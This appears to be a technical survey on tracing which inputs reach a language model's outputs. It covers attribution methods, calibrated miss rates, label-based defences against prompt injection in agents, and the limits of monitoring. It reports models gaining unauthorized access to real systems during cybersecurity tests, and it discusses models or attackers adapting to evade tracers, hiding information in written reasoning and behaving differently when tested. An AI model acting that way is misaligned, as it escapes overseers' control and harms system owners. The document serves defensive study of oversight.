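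GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 labelled each span for reach. The procedure comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which sorted the relations between spans and outputs into 25 types, from word-for-word copying to no visible trace. Two of the Sightline paper's authors also labelled 200 of the new spans, and agreement among the five labellers was 0.74 (Fleiss' kappa).

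### The seven other methods

Three of the methods change the input. Leave-one-out removes a span and measures how far the log-probability of the recorded output falls. Replacement swaps the span for another value written by a language model and measures the change. ContextCite removes random sets of spans, 32 times in this test. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output's probability from which spans are present, and uses each span's coefficient as its score.

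Suppose Anna's departure time appears twice, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if either copy remains and −2 if neither does. Leave-one-out scores each copy 0, because removing one leaves the other in place. ContextCite scores each copy about 3, because over all four combinations of keeping or removing the copies, the log-odds average 4 with a given copy and 1 without it.

Fitting a new formula for every call is slow, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses attention weights to predict the effects of removal. AT2 learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each. In the paper's tests, it then scored a new call in less than half the time of a forward pass and did about as well as a formula fitted to that call with many removals.

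*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for finding planted text in long documents. It averages attention over all heads but counts only the five most attended tokens in each passage. It repeats this on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, because passages with the same instruction split the attention when they appear together. In one test, removing its five highest-ranked passages cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

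*RTBAS* (2025) uses a small recurrent network to select the parts of an agent's history that matter for its next action, based on summaries of the attention weights. The original version was trained on 40 labelled test cases and was right 81% of the time on test data. RTBAS then hides every message whose label is more restrictive than those of the selected parts. A mistake can hide text the agent needs, but the agent can't act on restricted text that the network failed to select. Sightline lacks this safeguard because it prunes a label while leaving the text in view.

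The seventh method is GIF, which Xu and colleagues summed over the first 32 output tokens.

### Results

Most spans reached the output, so a method that reported every span would be right about 87% of the time without distinguishing used spans from unused ones. Xu and colleagues therefore used Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for used and unused spans. Reporting every span scores about 47 on this measure.

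The other two columns give the percent chance that a randomly chosen used span scores above a randomly chosen unused one. For the duplicated content, the researchers added two more copies of a value to the prompt and tested whether each method ranked the original above an unrelated piece of text. The last column covers the 20% of outputs each model was most certain about. All figures are averages over the four models.

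| Method | All calls, Macro-F1 | Duplicated content | Most confident outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 84.5 | 99.6 | 93.4 |
| Replacement | 79.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| ContextCite | 77.8 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 77.3 | 63.0 | 87.1 |
| AT2 | 73.5 | 95.0 | 88.5 |
| RTBAS | 73.3 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| AttnTrace | 66.8 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| GIF | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

On the three ordinary transformers, Sightline led the best of the other methods by 4.5 to 6.2 points of Macro-F1. On Nemotron, its leads over Replacement and ContextCite were small enough to be due to chance. A simple formula based on the number of spans and the lengths of the prompt, span and output scored 64.0 to 65.6, about the same as GIF's overall score.

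Leave-one-out did worst on duplicated content, as expected, since it removes only one copy at a time. AttnTrace reports the same weakness in a test that planted a malicious instruction five times in documents of about 11,000 words. Only 17% of the passages leave-one-out picked were malicious, compared with 94% for a method that keeps one passage and removes all the others. As with patching, adding information finds duplicate copies that removing it misses.

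Sightline also did better on the 84 spans mentioned earlier, where one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it. It reported 80% of them, compared with 62% for ContextCite and 46% for leave-one-out.

In one check that didn't depend on labels, Xu and colleagues planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in 150 prompts per model, and 476 of the outputs repeated the planted value exactly. Sightline reported all 476, whereas AttnTrace and RTBAS found between 34 and 77%, depending on the model. Exact copying is probably the easiest kind of flow to detect, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the methods trace decisions like the café's "No".

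### Setting a threshold with a known miss rate

The threshold that gives the best accuracy doesn't limit how many true flows Sightline misses. Conformal calibration does, by using labelled flows to choose the threshold:

1. From each repository family, pick a random call site with at least one true flow, and then a random true flow from that site.
2. Score the chosen flows and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
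3. For $n$ families and a target miss rate $\alpha$, compute $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, rounding down.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. Report every span that scores at least that much, and drop the rest.

With 999 families and a target of 1%, $k$ is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Sightline misses a true flow from a new family only if the flow scores below the tenth-lowest of the other 999, which would put it among the ten lowest of all 1,000. If the flow is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of that is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This guarantee holds even if the scores are useless, but useless scores would drop few unused spans.

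Every rank is equally likely if the families are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them, including the new one, wouldn't change the probability of the data. Exchangeability holds if all the families come at random from the same source. It may fail if a company calibrates on public Python projects and deploys the tool on its own medical software. It also fails when attackers design prompts to evade the threshold.

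Flows from one program aren't exchangeable with flows from others, because the program's prompts often share a template and a method tends to miss them together. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives the similar example of a medical database with several measurements from each patient. Drawing one flow per family solves the problem, but *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that this discards much of the data and can make the results highly variable. A developer who has already labelled some of the program's calls might do better with *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), which covers new observations from a partly observed group.

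The 1% miss rate is an average over calibration sets. With the threshold at the tenth-lowest of 999 independent scores, the true miss rate is above 1% in about 46% of sets.

Choosing the sixth-lowest score instead leaves less than a 10% chance that the miss rate exceeds 1%. With these stricter thresholds, Sightline still dropped 34 to 58% of the unused spans, compared with 18 to 24% for the best other method on each model.

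The guarantee is also only an average over easy and hard calls. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues let each method miss 5% of true flows overall. In the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10% of true flows and GIF missed 27%. Calibrating each fifth separately fixes this, and Sightline could still drop 43 to 61% of unused spans with a target miss rate of 1%.

The next table shows the share of unused spans that each method dropped at a 1% target, averaged over the four models. The first column uses about 1,000 families from the same collection as the test calls. The second uses 152 to 155 families from the older collection.

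| Method | Same collection | Older collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 57% | 54% |
| AttnTrace | 24% | 19% |
| RTBAS | 23% | 27% |
| Replacement | 19% | 7% |
| AT2 | 18% | 15% |
| ContextCite | 16% | 3% |
| Leave-one-out | 16% | 8% |
| GIF | 4% | 13% |

Sightline's per-model figures in the first column ranged from 43.9% on Nemotron to 65.6% on Qwen3-8B. With only 155 families, $k$ is 1, so a single low-scoring flow sets the threshold. This probably explains why some methods dropped almost nothing in the second column. With fewer than 99 families, $k$ is 0 and the rule drops nothing.

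Even a 1% miss rate matters because most spans are used. If 130 of 1,000 spans are unused, Sightline on Qwen3-8B would remove about 85 unnecessary labels and about 9 necessary ones.

### Labels in an AI agent

Xu and colleagues also tested the methods on AgentDojo, using 120 tool-call turns by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack. Giving each tool call the labels of everything the agent had read attached unnecessary labels, a problem called label creep. With a 5% target miss rate, Sightline removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, AttnTrace removed 38%, and the other methods removed at most 16%. The difference between Sightline and AttnTrace could be due to chance.

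They then applied a policy that blocks any consequential tool call with an untrusted label. With Sightline's labels, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through, which is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 8%. The result also doesn't distinguish the methods well, since AT2, GIF and leave-one-out let through an average of one call or fewer. The attackers hadn't designed their instructions to evade Sightline.

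### Reading closed models through an open one

Like GIF, Sightline can analyze a closed model's calls by using an open model's attention instead. To test this, Xu and colleagues treated each of their four models as closed and analyzed its calls through the other three. Macro-F1 was between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than when Sightline used the model's own attention. For Nemotron's calls, all three transformers gave better results than Nemotron itself, probably because Nemotron has only four attention layers that Sightline can use.

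AttnTrace used Llama 3.1 8B to trace the outputs of much larger models, including GPT-5. It found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's answers, about the same as for Llama's own answers (93%).

The open model can show which text plausibly led to an answer, but its cache is not the closed model's. If the closed model stored 12:10 at the end of Anna's first sentence, the open model might store it elsewhere or not at all. The routing theorem likewise covers only the open model's computation.

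### How fair the comparison is

Xu and colleagues wrote the code for all seven rival methods, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage. They used the same settings and threshold rules on every model, froze every method before scoring the new calls, and ran a version of GIF that did better than the original.

The choice of labels matters more. Sightline was trained and tested on reach labels, while AT2 was trained to predict the effects of removal. Retraining AT2's head weights on reach labels raised its Macro-F1 from 71–76 to 76–81, so some of Sightline's lead comes from its training data. The training data doesn't seem to explain the whole lead, because all seven methods remained significantly behind Sightline on every model after getting the same labels and basic facts about each call.

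The labels also come from language models, and they have the same limitation as reach. If a span influenced the answer without leaving a visible sign, the labels would miss it, and Sightline would have learned to drop it.

### Why GIF does better in its own tests

GIF's own tests involved ranking many pieces of text by their influence on the same action, and the model's certainty has little effect on that ranking. The new test has fewer than two spans per call site on average, so a method needs one cutoff that works for every call.

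Suppose GIF scores a used span 0.002 and an unused span 0.0001 in a call where the model's output is nearly certain. In another call, where the output is uncertain, the scores are 5 and 0.3. GIF ranks the spans correctly both times, but any threshold low enough to keep the used span in the first call also keeps the unused span in the second. Confident outputs are common, so calibration sets GIF's threshold so low that GIF drops almost no spans.

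Štorek and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rankings, because they did not think scores from different methods shared a common scale. They also had no labels showing which text influenced each action, so they compared whole runs. A planted instruction that takes over an action is easier to identify than a formatting option that may or may not have affected a summary. AttnTrace's results probably differ for similar reasons, since it had to choose five passages out of a hundred or more after an attack had succeeded.

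### What a test of path patching would need

Xu and colleagues chose methods that identify which part of the input an output depended on, or that control information flow through language models. Path patching fits neither group because it was designed to test routes inside a model. The most similar method they tested is Replacement, which changes the source and lets the change spread along every route at once. Replacement had the second-highest average accuracy, which suggests that comparing two runs works well even with a single alternative value.

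A fair comparison would need internal sites whose roles are already known. Researchers could train small models to store a particular value at a particular position, much as MIB includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. They shouldn't use patching results as the answer key, since patching is one of the methods being tested. Each source would need several alternative values with the same number of tokens. The tests should include spare copies, values that the model stores but never reads, and pointers to values stored elsewhere. Each method should get separate scores for finding where the model stored a value and for finding which later positions read it.

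The methods should also have equal computing budgets. Cutting each head's read of each span in Qwen3-8B would take about 5.7 million forward passes for the 4,918 test spans. At about 0.15 seconds per pass, that is ten days on one graphics card, not counting any tests of relays.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the tracer wants to know and how many calls there are.

| Question | Where to start | How to check the result |
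|---|---|---|
| Which inserted values reached the output, across thousands of calls? | Sightline with a calibrated threshold | Have people label a random sample of the spans it drops |
| Which of many passages caused a known bad answer? | AttnTrace | Remove the top passages together and rerun the model |
| Which source influenced one action most? | GIF or a plain gradient | Try several replacements for the top sources |
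| Would a different value have changed this answer? | Replace the value and rerun the model | Include replacements that should reverse the decision |
| Which position stored a value, and which heads read it? | Attribution patching, to get a shortlist | Path patching on the shortlist |
| What did that position hold? | A linear probe with controls | Patch in states from donor prompts |
| Did anything remain after the software deleted the source? | Compare the saved cache with a fresh one | Repeat with a different deleted source |

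## What guarantees oversight needs, and which methods give them

Overseers use traces to settle questions about what a model did. A bank that screens loan applications with a model may have to show that an applicant's nationality did not affect a refusal. When an AI agent sends a strange email, its owner wants to know which document led to it. A safety team may want to know whether a model is reasoning about something its written output leaves out. A hospital has to ensure that patient records can't reach an outside address.

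One convincing result can be enough for the agent's owner. The bank and the hospital need to show that something did not or cannot happen, which is harder because it takes evidence about every route or every input. The safety team can prove that the model has hidden computations by finding one, but can't rule them out with any number of failed searches.

### Which guarantee supports which claim

| What the overseer wants to establish | Best available support | What it assumes | What breaks it |
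|---|---|---|---|
| A decision did not depend on an input | Exact independence, because a mask or a separate call left no route | The mask covers every layer and relay, and the input affects nothing else that the model receives | The input's length, state-space layers, text from a step that saw the input |
| The same, when the model did read the input | A bound on the effect of tiny changes | The change stays within a very small range | Replacing even one word |
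| Where one decision came from | Causal effects on tested prompts | The replacements include the alternatives that matter | Spare copies, backup heads, untested inputs |
| Which inputs the outputs used, over thousands of calls | An average miss rate on similar data | New calls resemble the labelled ones | New kinds of software, or a model or attacker that adapts |
| The model reasons in ways the text doesn't show | A decoded value that changes the answer when patched | The patch changes only that value | For claims that there is no such reasoning, any value in a form nobody looked for |
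| A forbidden flow can't get through | Rules that software enforces around the model | The labels are right, and every action passes through the checks | Timing, the choice of actions, wrong labels |

Only masks, separate calls and enforced rules can rule out a flow for untested inputs. Even then, the guarantee covers only the specified part of the input. If the bank removes the nationality field, the refusal can't depend on that field, but the model may still infer nationality from a place of birth elsewhere in the application.

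Bounds for tiny changes are easy to overrate. GIF's soundness theorem holds only as the noise approaches zero, and the certificates for GPT-2 did not cover replacing a single word. Neither would show how changing "French" to "Spanish" affects a loan decision.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

A tracer with a 1% miss rate misses about 100 of every 10,000 true flows. That may be acceptable for sorting loan files but not for keeping patient records inside a hospital, and confirming a much lower rate takes many more tests.

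If a method fails on a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent tests show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
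| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A perfect score can prove little, as Sightline's result on planted values shows. Each of the four models copied just 100 to 137 of these values, so Xu and colleagues conclude only that the miss rate on such copies is below 3% for each model.

Larger tests are limited more by the supply of independent cases and the accuracy of labels than by money. In the same study, having one language model label a span cost about $0.041, so three models could label 30,000 spans for roughly $3,700. But flows from the same program don't count as separate cases, so the study's 2,103 repository families would have to grow about 14-fold to supply 30,000 independent ones. The labels would also have to be nearly perfect. If one label in a hundred is wrong, labelling errors alone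 will produce far more apparent misses than the 1 in 10,000 rate being tested.

A miss rate also doesn't account for material that nobody searched. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan could not have found a fourth incident, however accurate it was on the transcripts it covered, because the company's search for relevant transcripts had missed the set containing it.

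Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring but weak evidence by itself, because a scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

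### When the model or an attacker adapts to the tracer

Someone who changes their behavior in response to the tracer breaks the assumption behind conformal calibration, that new flows resemble the labelled ones. Suppose 5% of flows now come from such a person and the tracer misses 60% of them, while it still misses 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 3.95\%$$

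or about four times the advertised rate. The old calibration data can't reveal the change because it contains no adapted flows.

An attacker can benefit from the tracer's misses without understanding the tracer. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of going unnoticed, 299 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one goes unnoticed. This is the tester's formula, applied to the attacker's chance of success, and it holds as long as the defenders don't act on the attempts they catch.

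Training can cause the same problem without an attacker. If developers reward a model for setting off fewer alarms, it gets the same reward whether the flow stops or takes a form that the tracer doesn't detect. Developers can keep some tracers out of training and recalibrate with fresh labels whenever the model changes. Neither measure restores the guarantee against an opponent who keeps adapting.

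A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. Test cases would then differ from real ones in a way that more testing of the same kind can't fix.

### Removing routes with masks and separate calls

Guarantees that hold against an adaptive opponent have to come from how the system works. For example, an attention mask can block chosen positions from reading others, as attention knockout does.

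To make the café answer independent of the departure time, the mask has to stop every later position from attending to "9:40" in every layer and head. At the input, no later vector depends on the departure time. Each layer then builds the later vectors only from vectors that don't depend on it, so the answer doesn't depend on it either. This argument also covers large changes, unlike the routing bound of Xu and colleagues, which gives a zero derivative in this case.

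The departure time can still have an effect through its length. "9:40" and "10:05" may split into different numbers of tokens, which changes the distance between the text before the time and the text after it. Attention scores usually depend on this distance. Software can prevent this by padding the field to a fixed length or by assigning fixed position numbers to the text that follows. In a hybrid model, the software would also have to keep the departure time out of the state-space layers, which an attention mask doesn't affect.

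A simpler way to remove the route is to use a separate call whose prompt leaves out the source. This works even for closed models, but whatever the first call passes on may reveal something about the source. If the first call processes Anna's email and passes on only whether she arrives after noon, the second call gets one bit. If the second call can send more queries, the bits add up, and 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Whether and when the second call happens may also reveal something. The second call also needs a fresh cache, since old entries can hold information from deleted text.

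All of this depends on the system being set up as its designers intended. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. An analysis of the intended setup would therefore not have applied to the system that ran.

### What FIDES proves and what it costs

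FIDES, the label-based controller from Microsoft, builds this separation into an agent. A basic agent adds every tool result to the conversation, so one untrusted email taints everything that follows. Costa and colleagues avoid this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner can have a second model with no tools summarize the variable that holds the emails, then pass the summary to the messaging tool without reading it. A hostile email might still make the summary empty or wrong, but it can't make the planner call a different tool.

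Some tasks require looking at the data. If the agent should add a meeting to the calendar only when an email asks for one, the planner has to find out whether an email does. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to true or false and add the answer's format to its label. A policy can then accept one untrusted bit where it would reject free text.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret data leaves everything public unchanged. The proof does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of actions, or from timing and the length of network packets. The café program would pass this test in the 9:40 run, even though its output reveals that Anna arrives after noon. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would essentially bar an agent that had read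 something secret from using any tool with public effects.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES when policy checks were off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policy allowed. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

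| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The averages are 84% for the unprotected agent, 42% for the basic agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 points. Better models therefore recover some of the lost usefulness, but part of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

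### Dropping labels by regenerating the answer

Costa and colleagues also describe a more permissive method by Siddiqui and colleagues that reduces label creep. It identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label.

Regenerating the answer from only the kept messages is safer than removing a label from the original response. If the analysis wrongly drops a message that mattered, the answer may get worse, but the dropped text can no longer affect it directly. One implicit flow remains, because the dropped text may have helped determine which messages were kept. The method also needs at least one more model call. Sightline could select the messages with less compute, and regenerating the answer afterwards would add a safeguard that Sightline lacks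 when it only prunes labels.

### CaMeL and the leak through an untaken branch

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model write the whole plan as a short program before it receives any untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an interpreter runs this program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't issue instructions to the first. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments' records and allows or denies the call.

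The program's branches can leak information, as they can in ordinary software. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL can leak a secret through a branch it doesn't take. Their example uses the trick from Fenton's program to reveal whether an account balance is above a threshold. The leak occurs because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs.

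CaMeL has a second leak, outside the part that tracks labels. When a policy blocks a program, the block can reveal one bit about the secret. An ordinary retry loop surrounds the interpreter, so a program that adapts to each result can repeat this until it has extracted the whole secret.

*SPA* (2026) handles branches by checking an agent's plan in advance. Every step inside a branch or loop takes on the label of the condition that controls it, as in Denning's branch rule. The checker rejects a step whose combined label violates the policy of the tool it would use.

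### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for any agent program, including programs that a model writes during the task. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language with built-in support for conversations with a model. A program can copy a conversation to ask a side question and then discard the copy, or it can clear the conversation and start again. Each value has a label, and a conversation's label covers everything sent to it. Any code in the model's response runs under that label.

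Models choose their outputs at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of each result that an observer can see, for two inputs that differ only in ways hidden from that observer. They may add up to less than one, because a run can also stop without a result. Garby and colleagues call $\mu$ and $\nu$ compatible if some set of probabilities $\omega$ with a total of at most one satisfies

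$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{for every result } q$$

They prove that every program in the language gives compatible probabilities for any such pair of inputs.

Suppose an agent prints "done" 90% of the time for one secret and 70% of the time for another, and otherwise stops. These two behaviors are compatible, since $\omega$ can give "done" a probability of 0.9. But if the agent prints "yes" 90% of the time for one secret and "no" 90% of the time for the other, $\omega$ would have to give the two outputs a total probability of at least 1.8, so the theorem rules this out.

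Stopping can still leak information, but the theorem limits how much. If $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the probabilities that the two runs give no result, then

$$\tfrac12\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \le \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2}$$

In the "done" example, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.2. If both runs always finish, the right side is zero and the probabilities must be equal. The guarantee covers one run, so an untracked retry loop around the program could accumulate leaks as it does with CaMeL.

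Useful agents sometimes need exceptions, so the language includes an instruction that marks untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that using it weakens the guarantee about trust but not the guarantee about secrets. Lean has checked the proofs, which are about the same interpreter that calls the model, so they apply to the software that runs rather than only to a description of it on paper.

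On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. If the runs were independent, this supports an attack success rate below about 0.5%. The agent always enforces its rules, yet it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

The proof treats the model as a function that takes the current conversation and gives probabilities for the next response. A server that kept cache entries computed from deleted text would not fit this description, because its responses could still depend on that text. The theorem therefore requires a fresh cache, as a separate call does.

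### Keeping labels from one task to the next

Most of these systems track labels during a single task. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which also records what an agent has disclosed in earlier tasks. For example, an agent might give an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight, and the user might later ask it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because GAAP logged the earlier disclosure, it treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and asks the user before sending it.

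GAAP can protect private data even when the model, the prompt and outside data are untrustworthy, but this depends on correct descriptions of what each tool does with its inputs and on users keeping private data out of their prompts. In tests, it blocked every attempt to disclose private data and lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. It protects only confidentiality, so a hostile document could still make the agent take harmful actions that don't disclose private data.

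Coding agents are harder to cover because they run arbitrary commands. *Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to the agent's command shell. It combines the labels of everything a command may have read and stores the result with each file, so the label persists into the next session. Each file has only one label, so a single secret line restricts the whole file, which is a form of label creep.

None of these systems explains what happens inside a model call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem. If Anna's email and the café's opening hours were in the same prompt, FIDES would correctly attach both labels to "No", but it could not show whether the model had stored 12:10 at the full stop or had never computed it. An overseer would need to know that to investigate how the model reached its answer, but not to stop Anna's travel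 plans from leaving the company.

### How far written reasoning can be monitored

Many overseers rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The experiments with filler tokens show that this reasoning can be incomplete, since some models computed intermediate values at positions where the text was meaningless.

Those were short calculations, and the model's depth limits how many steps it can chain together without writing them down. Written reasoning is therefore probably more informative about long plans than about quick judgments, such as whether a request looks like a test. How much a model can do without writing is likely to change as models improve, so limits measured on older models may not hold for newer ones.

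Training can also make the record less reliable. If graders reward or punish a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that graders like, whether or not its answers depend on it. Zvi Mowshowitz lists this grading pressure among the problems covered in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August report.

An overseer can test whether a written step affects the model's answer by editing that step. Suppose the model writes, "She arrives at 12:10," and then answers "No". The overseer changes 12:10 to 11:10 and lets the model continue. If the model still answers "No", it probably got the arrival time from somewhere else. If it switches to "Yes", it used the written time, though unwritten information may also have mattered.

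The overseer can get a firmer guarantee by passing only the written reasoning to a fresh model and using that model's answer. The final answer then can't depend on anything the first model kept in its cache but didn't write. This doesn't prove that the text means what it appears to mean. A 100-token explanation can hold up to about 1,700 bits, at 17 bits per token, so its wording could pass on information that a human reader doesn't notice. Rewording the explanation before passing it on would remove some of that capacity, but might change the meaning.

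### Evidence for monitoring and evidence for high-stakes claims

For routine monitoring, a known average miss rate is often enough, because a monitor can help people decide which actions to look at even if it misses some. It has to run all the time without much overhead, and its alarms have to be precise enough that people keep checking them. Recording Sightline's attention statistics while Qwen3-8B generates text adds only about 2% to the generation time. If a problem behavior repeats, a monitor has several chances to detect it, although a tracer that misses a flow once may miss similar flows for the same reason.

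The argument fails when one miss can cause irreversible harm or when an opponent chooses the cases, because an average rate is then the wrong measure. An overseer would need a guarantee that covers every input, such as one provided by a mask or an enforced rule, or would have to limit the damage from a missed flow.

Claims about whether a model is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend) are harder still to support. In its August report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely, using a series of claims worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though Anthropic concedes in the limitations section that these may be stronger than it thinks. No single test result could support the overall argument, which draws on experience with earlier models, knowledge of how the current ones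 were trained, alignment tests and monitoring.

METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, published an outside assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that, as a best guess, the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

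Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If limited capabilities are the main reason for confidence, that confidence will shrink as models improve. Better traces could replace part of it, for instance by showing how often a monitor misses hidden steps in realistic tasks. They would not settle whether a model is misaligned. Harmful aims would come from the weights, which carry no label, so a model could act on those aims even if it were independent of every suspicious input. Rules enforced outside the model, such as GAAP's limits on disclosure, restrict what a model can send out through its tools, whatever its aims, but they don't show whether it is misaligned.
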